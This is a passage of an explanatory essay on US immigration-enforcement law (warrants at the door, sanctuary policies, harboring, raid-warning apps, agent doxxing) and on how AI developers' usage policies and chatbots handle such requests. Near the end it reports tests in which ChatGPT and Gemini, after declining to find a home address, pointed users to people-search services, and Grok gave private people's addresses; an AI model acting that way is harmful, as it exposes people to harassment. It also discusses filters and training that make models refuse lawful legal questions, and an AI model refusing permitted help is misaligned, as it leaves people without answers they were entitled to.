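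ICE says it has suspended the policy. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said in March 2026 that he was reviewing its legality, and a government lawyer told a Boston court in December that the review was continuing. Three community groups asked that court to strike the memo down so that ICE can't revive it. La Opinión's *ICE podría entrar en casas sin orden judicial* (2026) reports that Judge Julia Kobick was uneasy about letting an agent enter a home on an administrative warrant alone, but that she questioned whether the groups had standing to sue and had not ruled by December 3. Minnesota residents have brought a separate case. The complaint by ACLU of Minnesota (2026) alleges that one of them, Abdulkadir Sharif Abdi, was living at home under ICE supervision when agents pushed through his door with only an administrative form. ICE held him for 23 days, until a judge ordered his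 release.

Since the memo, groups can no longer promise residents that officers will stay outside, but residents can still refuse consent, and most of the law still supports advising them to do so. The Boston plaintiffs go a little far when they say the memo has made it impossible to advise people. Lenita Reason, who runs the Brazilian Worker Center, says "we don't know what rights exist anymore" in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Halting ICE’s Home Invasion Policy*.

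### Officers at the door with a paper

Suppose officers knock on a woman's door and hold up a sheet headed "Warrant of Removal/Deportation". She tells a chatbot that ICE is at her door with a paper and asks what to do. She may have only a minute, so the answer should be short and in her language, and it should start with what to do rather than the law behind it.

A sound answer would tell a woman with ICE officers at her door to keep it closed and talk through it. She can ask the officers to hold the warrant up to a window, then look for the name of a court and a judge's signature. A warrant issued by ICE itself will have neither. She can say that she does not consent to their entering and wants to speak to a lawyer, and then stop answering questions, and she should not sign anything.

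She also needs to know what not to do, and ILRC's list has no warning about lying or false papers. She may refuse to say who is home, but if her husband is in the bedroom, she shouldn't tell the officers he's out. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal officer about something that matters to the case is a felony, and the Supreme Court held in *Brogan v. United States* (1998) that even a plain false "no" can count. Her husband shouldn't run out the back door, because running suggests he is likely to escape, and officers can use that to justify arresting him without a warrant. Nobody should show the officers false papers.

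Before 2026, a chatbot might have ended by telling her that the officers would have to leave. Now it should warn her that officers may force their way in if anyone in the home has a removal order, even though ICE says it has suspended that practice and a judge has found one such entry unconstitutional. If they do, nobody should block or push them. She can repeat that she does not consent, note names and badge numbers, and call a lawyer as soon as she can. Gibson's lawyers went to court and got him released within days.

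The chatbot should give this warning to anyone who asks, without first asking who in the home has a removal order. The woman may not want to tell a chatbot, and she may not know. If a hearing notice went to an old address, her husband could have missed the hearing and been ordered removed without either of them seeing the order.

The rest of the answer depends on the paper:

| What the officers have | May they enter without consent? |
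|---|---|
| No warrant | No, except in an emergency. |
| An administrative arrest warrant | No, except in an emergency. |
| An administrative warrant of removal (Form I-205) | Disputed. ICE claims the power when there is a final removal order, but says it has suspended its use. |
| An arrest warrant from a judge | Yes, if the person it names lives there and officers have reason to believe that person is inside. |
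| A search warrant from a judge | Yes, at the address it lists. |

If they have either of the judge's warrants, she should let them in. Keeping them out by force would be a crime, but she can still stay silent.

### Homan's charge and the replies

Homan complained on CNN in January 2025, a week into Trump's second term, that immigrants in Chicago were so well educated about their rights that ICE had trouble arresting them. The next month Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York held an online session on immigrants' rights, and Homan said he had asked the Justice Department whether that kind of help amounted to impeding enforcement. Williams reported that other officials had also long resented the limits on pursuing people on private property.

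Homan seems to reason that ICE has the authority to arrest removable people, that the guidance makes those arrests harder, and that the people who teach it intend this. By that reasoning, they are helping others evade the law even if nobody they teach does anything illegal. Much of this is true. ILRC itself writes that knowing your rights "might prevent a federal immigration arrest", and it describes refusing entry as one of a person's best defenses against such an arrest. Justice Kavanaugh took a similar view of what people want from the advice when he wrote that the wish to avoid immigration stops deserves little weight.

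The law does not treat teaching people their rights as obstruction. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects even speech that urges people to break the law, unless the speaker intends to bring about lawbreaking right away and is likely to succeed. Someone who tells a crowd that they may keep their doors shut is not urging them to break any law. Federal law also makes it a crime to encourage a noncitizen to live in the country unlawfully, but in *United States v. Hansen* (2023) the Court read that statute as covering only people who intentionally solicit or help with specific unlawful acts. General advice about warrants falls well outside the statute. A teacher who helped a particular man evade the officers looking for him would be in a much weaker legal position.

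The First Amendment also limits how officials may respond to people who teach these rights. Andrew Lattarulo, a Massachusetts immigration lawyer, posts videos in Portuguese about immigrants' rights and has criticized the government's enforcement. Federal agents took his phone at Boston's airport in September 2025. On November 13, 2026, a judge found that he would probably be able to show that they were retaliating for his speech, according to RadarOnline's *Judge Blocks ICE From Searching Immigration Lawyer's Phone After Finding Possible Retaliation* (2026). The government says it was investigating his firm's employment practices, and the case is not over. The finding also rests on his criticism of the government, so it only indirectly supports people who just teach rights.

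The other reply is that officers have to respect these rights whether or not the resident has heard of them. If a woman refuses to open her door and ICE leaves, she hasn't defeated a lawful arrest, because the officers had no right to arrest her inside her home. For years ICE taught its recruits that a warrant of removal does not by itself authorize a search. It would be strange to keep that rule from residents. Thao's case suggests that citizens need the same information.

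ICE may not be able to get a judge's warrant as easily as defenders of the guidance often suggest. The Boston plaintiffs themselves argue that a judicial warrant requires probable cause of a crime, and a visa overstayer may not have committed one. He might avoid arrest at home for as long as he stays inside and keeps his door closed. This is a real drawback and the strongest point in Homan's favor. But it comes from the constitutional rule, and hiding that rule from the people it protects would not be a fair way to reduce it. ICE can still wait for him outside, or ask Congress to let judges approve entry for civil arrests.

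### Whether the guidance reduces arrests

The best-known evidence that the guidance works is Homan's complaint about Chicago, which was one official's impression. Advocates and local governments "have spent years successfully urging" people not to open their doors without a judge's warrant, according to Marshall Independent's *Immigration officers assert sweeping power to enter homes without a judge’s warrant* (2026). But ILRC says most people let officers in when asked. Some people may have learned to refuse while most still consent, but neither source gives figures.

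Measuring the effect of know-your-rights guidance on arrests would be hard. A researcher would need to know which of the people ICE approached had been to a training or carried a card, including those it failed to arrest. Groups also have reason to hold more trainings where they expect raids, so a simple comparison of cities could make the guidance look useless even if it helped people avoid arrest.

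Research on consent gives some reason to doubt that telling people they can refuse a search makes them more likely to do so. In experiments published in 2019, the psychologists Roseanna Sommers and Vanessa Bohns asked people in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over for a search. In the first experiment, 100 of 103 people did. In the second, telling some participants that they could refuse did not significantly reduce how many complied. Armed officers at the door would presumably be harder to refuse than a researcher. But people at a know-your-rights workshop may rehearse what to say, and they have more reason to refuse than the participants did. The result is more worrying for a chatbot that someone consults for the first time when officers are already at the door.

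When people don't open their doors to ICE, officers may still arrest some of them elsewhere. Street arrests have risen steeply since 2025. This may be because fewer people are opening their doors, but the roving patrols could explain the rise just as well. The guidance probably prevents some arrests at home, but nobody has shown that it lowers the total number of arrests.

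## Sanctuary, shelter and warnings about raids

Some people ask AI assistants for help with more than teaching immigrants their rights. A pastor might ask whether the church may house a family with a removal order, a city clerk whether she has to let ICE into the records room, and a neighbor where people have seen agents that morning. These helpers may risk more than the immigrants do, since someone who hides a visa overstayer can go to prison for up to five years, even though the overstayer may have committed no crime.

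The word "sanctuary" is confusing because people use it both for a city that won't help ICE and for a church that takes in a family. The Constitution protects the city's choice, but the church has no comparable protection.

### What a sanctuary city can refuse to do

Under a typical sanctuary policy, jails decline ICE's requests to keep people past their release dates for agents to pick up, and police don't share information about them with ICE. ICE can still make arrests anywhere in a sanctuary city, and a chatbot should say so when someone asks whether they would be safe in Chicago.

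Cities can do this because the federal government may not "commandeer" state and local officials, meaning order them to carry out federal policy. The Supreme Court bases this rule on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court held that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it held that Congress also could not forbid states to legalize sports betting, because forbidding a legislature to pass a law also commandeers it.

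The Trump administration argues that sanctuary policies obstruct federal officers rather than merely declining to help them. It sued Illinois, Chicago and Cook County, lost, and appealed to the Seventh Circuit, which heard argument on October 29, 2026, but did not rule that day. *Judges Weigh Trump Appeal After Lawsuit Seeking to Overturn, Illinois, Chicago Sanctuary* (Masterson, 2026) describes the government's main practical complaint, which is that local jails won't hand people over or tell ICE about them, so agents have to wait outside and make more dangerous arrests on a public street. That danger may be a good reason for a state to cooperate, but it doesn't show that the law requires cooperation. Judge Rebecca Taibleson said that federal immigration law had "clearly stopped short of requiring" it.

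Trial courts have mostly sided with the cities. On October 15 a federal judge upheld New York City's limits on sharing information with ICE and assisting it. The government had argued that it only wanted to remove obstacles, not to compel anyone. The judge answered that without those laws the city could not stop its employees from spending city money and time on federal enforcement, and called the government's theory "a backdoor around the Tenth Amendment" (Somin 2026, *Trump Loses Another Sanctuary City Case*). Ilya Somin, a law professor who supports sanctuary policies, had written the month before of a "long list" of federal defeats and one rare federal win, based on the Constitution's Contracts Clause. Colorado is defending its own laws in the Tenth Circuit.

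The clerk's answer depends on where she works. In New Jersey, an order by Governor Mikie Sherrill keeps immigration officers out of nonpublic areas of state property unless they have a court order or another unusual justification. *Trump Loses Two More Sanctuary City Cases* (Somin, 2026) explains that a federal court upheld the order because the state doesn't have to let ICE use its buildings. But Texas and Florida forbid their cities to adopt sanctuary policies, and the anti-commandeering rule doesn't protect a city from its own state. Under a federal statute, 8 U.S.C. 1373, local governments also can't stop employees from telling federal officials about someone's immigration status. Courts have disagreed about whether that statute is constitutional after *Murphy*. The clerk should ask her city's lawyer before officers arrive, and a chatbot can help her write the question.

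In April 2025 a reporter asked Homan whether leaders of sanctuary states should go to prison for harboring. He said "Absolutely" and added that it was coming. Latin Times (2025) reported that a chatbot posting on X as DOGEai replied that sanctuary policies only limit local involvement and that ICE can still make arrests. The chatbot had the stronger argument, because a jail that releases a man on his normal release date has not hidden him from anyone. A year later the Justice Department had still not used the harboring law against the officials who most visibly defied ICE, according to Rocky Mountain Voice (2026).

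### How local cooperation with ICE affects immigrants

Supporters of sanctuary policies say that immigrants stop calling the police when the police work with ICE, while opponents say that the policies put dangerous people back on the street. After a judge dismissed the government's case against Rochester, New York, in September 2026, White House spokeswoman Lauren Bis cited the murder of Laken Riley, a Georgia nursing student, according to Blaze News' *Obama judge DISMISSES Trump lawsuit against New York city's sanctuary policies* (2026). But the release she pointed to, of Riley's killer, was due to a lack of detention space rather than a city's refusal to cooperate.

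In one survey experiment, researchers randomly varied what 594 undocumented immigrants learned about local enforcement. People who learned that local officers were working with ICE said they would be less likely to report crimes or attend public events where police might be present. They also said they would be less likely to use services that ask for contact details, put their children in day care or after-school programs, or look for a new job. However, people don't always act the way they say they would in a survey.

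Studies of actual behavior support this, but most measure fear of enforcement in general rather than cooperation by local police. Ashley Muchow and Catalina Amuedo-Dorantes (2020) used Google searches to track awareness of immigration enforcement in Los Angeles. In districts with more Latino noncitizens, domestic violence calls per person fell 3% when awareness rose by one standard deviation, a moderately large increase. Kari White and colleagues (2014) found that after Alabama passed a harsh immigration law in 2011, Latinos used county health services less, including immunizations, apparently avoiding care that the law still allowed them to get.

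Research on crime gives little support to the opponents. Elina Treyger, Aaron Chalfin and Charles Loeffler (2014) found no measurable drop in crime from Secure Communities, a program that used immigration records to check the fingerprints of everyone local police arrested. David Hausman (2020) found that sanctuary policies cut deportations by about a third without raising crime. Both studies cover earlier years, when ICE arrested far fewer people, so the effects may be different now.

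This research matters most for a woman who asks a chatbot whether the police will call ICE if she reports her husband for hitting her. A vague warning about the risk could keep her from calling. The chatbot should look up whether her local police department contacts ICE in such cases and tell her about domestic violence groups that can speak to the police with her. It should also mention the U visa, which is for victims of certain crimes who help investigators.

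### When shelter becomes harboring

Private helpers can be prosecuted for harboring under 8 U.S.C. 1324. National Immigration Project (2017) lists three things prosecutors must prove. The noncitizen must have entered or remained in the country unlawfully. The defendant must have known this or recklessly disregarded it, which roughly means ignoring an obvious risk that it was true. And the defendant must have concealed, harbored or shielded the person from detection, or attempted to. The maximum sentence is five years for each person harbored, or ten if the defendant did it for financial gain.

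Congress never defined "harbor", and the courts disagree about whether openly giving someone a place to stay is enough. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires conduct that substantially helps a person remain unlawfully and prevents the authorities from detecting them, according to CLINIC's *Harboring Overview of the Law* (2019). The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the West, once defined "harbor" as "afford shelter to". Georgetown Law's *Fact Sheet on Sanctuary Cities and the Federal Crime of Harboring* (2025) notes that the court expressly rejected the argument that harboring requires hiding someone from officers. Later Ninth Circuit cases have also looked for an intent to break the law.

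The Fifth Circuit's position is less clear. In a 1981 case, *Varkonyi*, it said that harboring covers any conduct that tends to substantially help someone remain unlawfully. But it also said that the statute's words imply "that something is being hidden from detection", according to a later trial court's quotation in *United States v. Belevin-Ramales*. A prosecutor in Texas could cite the first statement against a church, which could cite the second in its defense.

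The most reassuring case for ordinary people is *United States v. Costello* (2012). Deanna Costello let her boyfriend live with her although she knew he was undocumented. The Seventh Circuit reversed her harboring conviction because she had only lived with him and had not given him a refuge where officers were unlikely to look.

In its *Open letter to federal magistrate judges on Sec 1324* (2025), the ACLU wrote that courts have "consistently held" that merely providing housing is not harboring. It wrote the letter after agents obtained a warrant to search student housing at Columbia University. The letter's best authority is a Fourth Circuit observation that every precedential appellate decision on the question has found that renting to an undocumented person, "without more", is not harboring. This is strong support for a landlord who rents to everyone on the same terms, but weaker support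 for someone who takes in a family because ICE is looking for them.

#### May our church house a family with a removal order?

The statute has no general exemption for churches. It has a narrow one for religious groups that house certain unpaid ministers and missionaries who have belonged to the denomination for at least a year, but it doesn't cover sheltering an ordinary family. In the 1980s, prosecutors in Arizona won convictions against church workers who had helped Central Americans enter the country and hide from the authorities. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in *United States v. Aguilar* (1989) and rejected the workers' religious-freedom defense. Congress has since passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which could give a church a better defense, but a pastor would need a lawyer's advice before relying on it.

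The pastor who asks about a family with a removal order knows that they probably have no permission to stay, so the case would depend on what the church does. If it houses them openly, perhaps even telling ICE that they are there, it has a good defense in courts that require concealment, but a weaker one under the Ninth Circuit's definition. If it moves them to a back room when officers come, or lies about where they are, it is in serious trouble almost anywhere.

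Openly sheltering a family in a church increases the family's risk, because ICE will know where they are and has had no general policy of staying away from churches since January 2025. Officers still ordinarily need a judicial warrant to enter private living quarters, though the disputed memo on removal orders adds some risk that they will enter without one.

St. Bridget's parish in Postville, Iowa, shows why churches shelter immigrants despite the legal risk. After a raid on the town's meatpacking plant in 2008, frightened families slept on the church floor until the threat of arrest eased. *Road to Liability* (2017) describes the parishioners as potentially liable for harboring. An assistant can explain this risk to a pastor and help find a lawyer before a family moves in, but it should not suggest where in the building to hide them. The church can pay for the family's lawyer, bring food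 and go with them to hearings with much less legal risk.

Teachers face less risk, because the Supreme Court held in *Plyler v. Doe* (1982) that states may not deny undocumented children a free public education, so teaching them can hardly count as harboring. A neighbor who brings groceries or looks after the children is also unlikely to be breaking the law. Knowingly employing someone who has no permission to work is itself illegal, and an employer who provides workers with hidden housing or false papers could also face a harboring charge.

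#### Encouraging someone to stay

Section 1324 also bans encouraging a noncitizen to live in the country unlawfully. Read literally, the ban could cover a grandmother who tells her grandson not to go back to Honduras. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court considered whether the law was so broad that it violated the First Amendment. Helaman Hansen had made nearly $2 million by selling hundreds of noncitizens a false promise that adult adoption would make them citizens.

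The Court upheld the law 7–2, but only by limiting it to intentional soliciting or helping. Justice Amy Coney Barrett took this to be the special meaning of "encourages or induces" in criminal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules That Statutory Criminalization of Encouraging or Inducing Illegal Immigration* (2023) says that, under that reading, the law was not "facially overbroad". It does not cover the grandmother or a charity that tells undocumented people about a food bank.

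In *Hansen*, the Court did not decide whether the First Amendment allows the government to punish someone for soliciting a civil violation, so there is some doubt about whether a helper can be punished for deliberately urging a particular person to overstay a visa. The ruling also does not help anyone charged with hiding people, because a different part of the statute covers harboring.

### The Dugan case and physically stopping an arrest

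Hannah Dugan, a county judge in Milwaukee, is the best-known official the administration has prosecuted for helping someone avoid ICE. In April 2025, agents came to her courthouse with an administrative warrant for Eduardo Flores-Ruiz, who was due before her on misdemeanor domestic violence charges. Dugan sent the agents to the chief judge's office and let Flores-Ruiz out through a private door. Agents caught him outside after a short chase, and the government later deported him (WUWM, *Former Milwaukee County judge Hannah Dugan fined $5,000 in ICE obstruction case*, 2026).

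In December 2025 a jury acquitted Hannah Dugan of concealing Flores-Ruiz, a misdemeanor, but convicted her of obstructing a pending federal proceeding, a felony. Jurors later said that the difference came down to the trial judge's instructions. All Rise News' *Why Hannah Dugan's conviction could get reversed* (2026) explains that the concealment charge required her to know that ICE wanted Flores-Ruiz. There was no direct evidence that she knew this. The obstruction charge required only "sufficient knowledge" of the immigration proceedings.

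In April 2026, after Dugan had resigned, the Fourth Circuit reversed the obstruction conviction of a man who had escaped from ICE custody. It held that an ICE arrest is not a "pending proceeding" under the statute used to convict Dugan. Dugan's lawyers then argued that her conviction was invalid too. CBS News' *Federal judge weighs whether to overturn former Wisconsin judge Hannah Dugan's obstruction* reported that prosecutors told the trial judge, Lynn Adelman, that the Fourth Circuit was wrong and that a proceeding could last "a couple minutes" or "a couple years". Adelman let the verdict stand because he thought the facts of the two cases differed, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge Loses Bid To Undo ICE Obstruction Conviction*.

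Prosecutors asked for 15 to 21 months in prison. On July 8 Adelman fined Dugan $5,000 instead, and she appealed to the Seventh Circuit the next day. Most recently, in late October, the Justice Department defended the conviction in that court (Keckley, 2026, *DOJ Backs Ex-Wisconsin Judge's ICE Obstruction Conviction*). If Dugan wins on the meaning of "proceeding", prosecutors will find it harder to bring felony charges against people who obstruct ICE without using force. For now, a chatbot should tell a court employee who asks about this that a sanctuary policy may allow her to decline to help ICE, but doesn't protect her if she personally steers a wanted man away from officers.

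Even if Dugan won the appeal on every point, a group that pulled a man away from agents to stop his arrest would still be breaking the law, because forcibly impeding a federal officer is a separate crime. An assistant should refuse to plan that, but it can still tell the group what they may do. They can film from a distance, protest, ask the agents for names and a warrant, remind the man that he can stay silent, and call a lawyer.

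Being charged doesn't prove that protesters broke the law, either. Wood (2026) reported in *Ill. Judge Sets Chicago DOJ Testimony Despite Bid For Clarity* that a federal judge in Chicago had ordered the US attorney, Andrew Boutros, to testify in December about possible falsehoods and undue influence behind the push to prosecute six ICE protesters.

### Apps that warn of raids

Joshua Aaron, a software developer in Texas, released an iPhone app called ICEBlock in April 2025. Users marked on a map where they had seen agents, and the app alerted other users within five miles. On October 2 Attorney General Pam Bondi told Fox News that the government had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", and that Apple had complied. WRTV's *Federal judge rules in favor of Indiana man who launched app tracking* (2026) quotes her statement. Aaron sued the government that December.

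Apple also removed Eyes Up, an app by Mark Hodges of Indiana that collects users' videos of ICE operations, though it had approved the app in August. Facebook took down a Chicago group where people reported ICE sightings two days after the activist Laura Loomer complained online to Bondi and Kristi Noem. Hodges and the group's founder, Kassandra Rosado, sued in February 2026, and their case moved faster than the other developer's.

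In April Judge Jorge Alonso found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by coercing Facebook and Apple. He noted that Facebook's moderators had found only five posts and comments that broke its rules, out of thousands of posts and tens of thousands of comments, according to Law&Crime's *Trump admin violated First Amendment by forcing Facebook and Apple to remove* (2026). In November the government settled and accepted a permanent injunction against pressuring the companies, The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) reported. Apple can still reject ICE monitoring apps under its own rules.

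#### Officer safety and free speech

Officials say that these apps help people attack agents. Apple told Hodges much the same, that his app could be used to harm officers by showing where they were, according to MacTech's *Court says the U.S. government can’t make Apple remove ICE reporting apps* (2026). The fear has some basis. Eight days before Apple removed ICEBlock, a gunman fired on an ICE office in Dallas and killed two detainees, and officials said he had searched for apps that track agents. But he attacked a fixed office, whose public address he could have found without an app. The safety argument is stronger against a live map of agents in the street than against a video archive like Eyes Up.

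The free speech argument is that agents are public officials working in public, and that people may tell each other what they see. In Indiana Public Media's *Federal judge grants injunction for ICE tracker sites* (2026), Colin McDonnell, a lawyer for the group that brought the Eyes Up case, described this as a right to "discuss, record and criticize" what law enforcement does in public. Courts have protected similar warnings elsewhere. In *Friend v. Gasparino* (2023), the Second Circuit sided with a Connecticut man whom police had arrested for holding a "Cops Ahead" sign near a traffic operation.

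Warning particular people that officers are about to check them can still be a crime. In *United States v. Rubio-Gonzalez* (1982), the Fifth Circuit held that warning undocumented workers about an immigration inspection counted as concealing or shielding them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). Yet California requires employers to tell workers when officials have given notice of an employment records inspection. An employer who asks a chatbot what they may tell staff therefore needs to say whether officers have announced a records inspection or have already arrived at the workplace.

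It is much safer for an assistant to help a neighbor who asks where raids have been reported nearby. If it can search the web, it should give her recent public reports, with times and sources. It should add that some reports will be wrong or out of date, and that a lack of reports doesn't mean a street is safe. It doesn't need to know her immigration status, because a citizen might want to avoid the same street after what happened to Jason Gavidia. If she says that agents are waiting for her brother and asks which exit they aren't watching, the assistant should decline, because answering would help him escape a particular arrest. It should instead tell her what he can lawfully say and refuse to do if the agents stop him.

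### Identifying agents and finding their homes

Bondi and Noem said people were using the Chicago Facebook group to "dox" agents, which means publishing personal information that exposes them to harassment. But a post that agents are outside a supermarket doesn't reveal who they are or where they live. An assistant should treat requests for agents' names or home addresses separately from requests about raids.

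People can have good reasons to want an agent's name. A woman shoved by a masked agent may need it for a complaint or a lawsuit. An assistant can help her write down the time, place, agency, vehicle and badge number, and explain how to complain or find a lawyer, who may be able to get the name through a court. It shouldn't try to identify the agent from his face. After an officer killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, people used AI to create pictures of him without his mask. The faces were invented, and some users gave them the name of a man who had nothing to do with the shooting.

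Federal law (18 U.S.C. 119) makes it a crime to publish a federal officer's home address or personal phone number with intent to threaten or intimidate the officer or to encourage violence. An immigration agent's family may also live at the address. Someone with a complaint can send it to the agency, so refusing every request for an agent's home address does little harm.

Chatbots don't consistently refuse to help find someone's home address. In tests reported in *Dear Chatbots*, published in January, Sherman (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", and all four declined at first. He then asked ChatGPT and Gemini where else he could find one. Gemini named specific people-search services, while ChatGPT described types of sources and named services only when he asked again. The technology site Futurism had earlier found that Grok gave correct, current home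 addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who were not public figures.

Neither test involved ICE agents, and Sherman didn't name a person, so the models might behave differently when a user gives an agent's name and sounds angry. The follow-up answers should still concern developers, because a refusal does little to protect an agent if the user can learn where to look from the next reply.

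## What AI developers' rules say about these requests

OpenAI and Anthropic each mention immigration once in their usage policies, in rules that are mainly about software that decides or acts on someone's case. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) list "migration" among the areas where a human has to review high-stakes automated actions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists "determining immigration, asylum, or citizenship status" among the decisions that a qualified person has to review. Neither policy specifically permits or bans asking a chatbot how to avoid arrest by immigration officers. Those requests come under the general clauses on illegal activity, fraud, privacy and legal advice.

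A usage policy binds customers, who can lose their accounts for breaking it, but it doesn't specify how the model should reply. If a company bans using its model to buy false papers, the model might refuse in one line, or refuse and then explain how to apply for a real work permit. Developers address that choice in a model specification or, in Anthropic's case, a constitution.

### Illegal activity, false papers and privacy

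OpenAI's current usage policies took effect on November 20, 2026. They prohibit "illicit activities, goods, or services" without defining "illicit". Anthropic's current policy took effect on November 12, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026). The policy's clause on illegal activity names a few offenses, such as dealing in controlled drugs, and also bans using Claude to "violate any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction".

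Anthropic's clause, read literally, covers civil violations as well as crimes. It makes more sense to ask whether a person is using Claude to carry out the unlawful act itself, because a very strict reading could bar someone who has overstayed a visa from using Claude even to find an apartment, which can't be the clause's purpose. Asking what the law requires doesn't violate it, even if the answer helps the person avoid ICE.

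Anthropic also forbids customers to "engage in or facilitate human trafficking or prostitution". OpenAI's usage policies don't mention trafficking, but its *Model Spec* (2025) included "human trafficking or forced labor" among the severe harms that OpenAI's models should never facilitate. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026 and left these prohibitions unchanged, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi.

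A model could easily confuse trafficking with smuggling or harboring, which neither company names in these clauses. Trafficking generally means exploiting people for labor or sex through force, fraud or coercion, while smuggling means bringing a willing person across a border illegally. The trafficking rules would apply to an employer who asked how to stop undocumented workers from leaving, but not to a pastor who asked about taking in a family. The general ban on illegal activity might still cover the pastor's plan if it involved hiding the family.

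The rules are clearest on false papers. Anthropic bans using Claude to "create, buy, or sell falsified documents", and its examples include fake IDs, government documents and employment records. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) had no such clause, only bans on counterfeit goods and "any illegal activity". OpenAI still doesn't name forged documents, but it bans fraud, deceit and illicit goods, and a forged work permit would very likely fall under at least one of those bans.

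Both companies also prohibit violence and intimidation. These rules cover most plans to fight off agents, but some ways of stopping an arrest are nonviolent. If a group asked how to block a van by sitting in front of it, the model would have to rely on the general clauses and on obstruction law.

#### What the privacy clauses mean for raid reports

Anthropic's privacy rules could affect people who report raids. The company forbids customers to "target or track a person" without consent by monitoring their location or movements, in real time or from older data. It also forbids unmasking or locating people to harass them. OpenAI prohibits collecting, monitoring or distributing people's "private or sensitive information" without their authorization.

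A neighbor who asks where agents were this morning isn't tracking a particular person. A developer who asks Claude to help build a live map of agents comes closer to what Anthropic prohibits, especially if the map follows individual vehicles from day to day. Anthropic exempts journalism and "aggregated or anonymized analysis" unless someone uses them for a prohibited purpose. A map that shows only the street and time of each sighting might qualify, but Anthropic doesn't discuss this case, and a stricter reading would also be reasonable.

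The rules are much clearer about requests for a particular agent's home address. Both policies prohibit customers from seeking the address in order to harass the agent. Anthropic also prohibits facial recognition, so a woman who was shoved by a masked agent may not use Claude to identify him from a photograph, even if she has good reasons. The same clauses should protect her too, and they would prohibit a stranger from trying to find out where an undocumented family lives in order to frighten them.

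### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large developers also rely on general language. Google's December 2024 Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids using its models to facilitate illegal activities or violations of law. It also bans fraud and tracking people without their consent, and it restricts automated decisions made without human supervision that harm someone's rights in areas such as law and housing. Google may make exceptions, including for educational purposes or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. If general guidance on what to do when ICE knocks needed an exception, the educational one would likely cover it.

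Meta's April 2025 acceptable use policy for Llama 4 bans furthering illegal activity and lists human trafficking as an example. It also bans the unlicensed practice of law. But the policy is weak evidence about how Meta's own chatbot should answer, because it applies to outside developers who build on the Llama models, and Meta moved on to its Muse models in 2026.

Meta has also published Llama Guard, a model that other developers can use to filter a chatbot's replies. The third version, from 2024, has a category for "specialized advice", which includes legal advice. If a business switched on every category, the filter could block an answer about warrants, even though nobody involved was breaking the law. A user would probably see this as the chatbot refusing to discuss immigration.

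xAI, which makes Grok, tells customers in its acceptable use policy to comply with the law and not to harm people. The instructions it published for Grok 4.1 in November 2025 come closer to the questions here. They told the model not to assist users who are clearly trying to commit crimes. "Clearly" gives the user the benefit of the doubt, and "crimes" leaves out civil violations such as overstaying a visa. Under that wording, Grok would have less reason than a model following Google's policy to worry about someone who wants to avoid a checkpoint. xAI has released newer models since, and it can change these instructions whenever it likes.

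None of these three texts mentions avoiding immigration officers.

### Who needs a lawyer's involvement

Practice Source reported that OpenAI's new policy prohibited "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The policy alarmed some people in October 2025 because they thought it meant ChatGPT would stop answering legal questions. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health, publicly denied this and said that the model's behavior hadn't changed.

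The November 2026 wording is clearer. OpenAI now prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a professional. This would apply to a company that sold an "AI immigration attorney", but not to an undocumented woman who asks ChatGPT about her own case. The company also couldn't suggest that the AI has a license.

Anthropic's rule covers more ordinary help. A "qualified person" must review a legal recommendation before it goes to someone who might rely on it, and the recipient must be told that AI helped produce it. The rule applies to "advising an individual on their legal rights, obligations, or liability", telling them what to do in a specific legal matter, and preparing legal documents for them to sign or file. It doesn't cover explaining what a law says without applying it to the person's circumstances.

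A legal aid group might run a Spanish-language chatbot on Claude and get a message from a woman who says officers are outside with a form signed by an ICE official. The chatbot can explain that such a form has traditionally given officers no right to enter without consent. If it tells her that she doesn't have to let these officers in, it is advising an individual on her rights, and a qualified person should have reviewed the advice first. There is no time for that review while officers are at the door. The group could have its lawyers write the answers in advance and let the chatbot choose among them by a fixed rule, since Anthropic exempts fixed rules that leave the model no judgment about the individual. The chatbot could also keep to general statements, such as ILRC's advice to everyone that "You can keep the door closed and ask to see a judge's signature", which would be nearly as useful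 to her.

The rule matters more for the parent preparing for detention. If the same chatbot drafts a form naming an aunt as the children's guardian, it is preparing a legal document, and a lawyer or another qualified person has to check it. The review requirement seems right, because a form that doesn't meet the state's requirements might fail when the family needs it.

OpenAI's separate rule on high-stakes actions applies to software that acts for the user, for example by filing a change of address with the immigration court. It requires "human review" but doesn't say that the human must be a professional. An immigrant who reads and approves the form before the software sends it would arguably satisfy this rule. Anthropic would want someone qualified to review the form if a business had built the tool.

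#### Anthropic's change on legal advice

Anthropic used to train its model to refer users to lawyers. Its first constitution, published in May 2023, was a list of principles for training. The model compared two draft answers and picked the one that better fit a principle, and Anthropic then trained it to prefer answers like that. One principle, based on rules that DeepMind had written for an earlier chatbot, favored the answer that seemed less like specific legal advice. The model should "instead suggest asking a lawyer", though it could answer general questions about the law.

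A model trained on that principle could still tell users that officers generally need a judge's warrant to enter a home. But if someone asked whether to go to a court hearing, training would have favored an answer that referred them to a lawyer over one that explained what would probably happen if they didn't go.

In May 2024, Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* announced that organizations using Claude for legal guidance would have to take extra precautions. The policy took effect that June and required a qualified professional to review legal advice before it reached the public. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) clarified that these requirements covered only what consumers see, so a law firm could use Claude for internal work without meeting them.

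By contrast, the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 says Claude should give frank advice that fits the person's situation and comes from care for them rather than defensive caution. Anthropic says an unhelpful answer has real drawbacks and is not a safe default. It also warns against training a model to recommend professional help automatically, even when that doesn't serve the person, because the model might come to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

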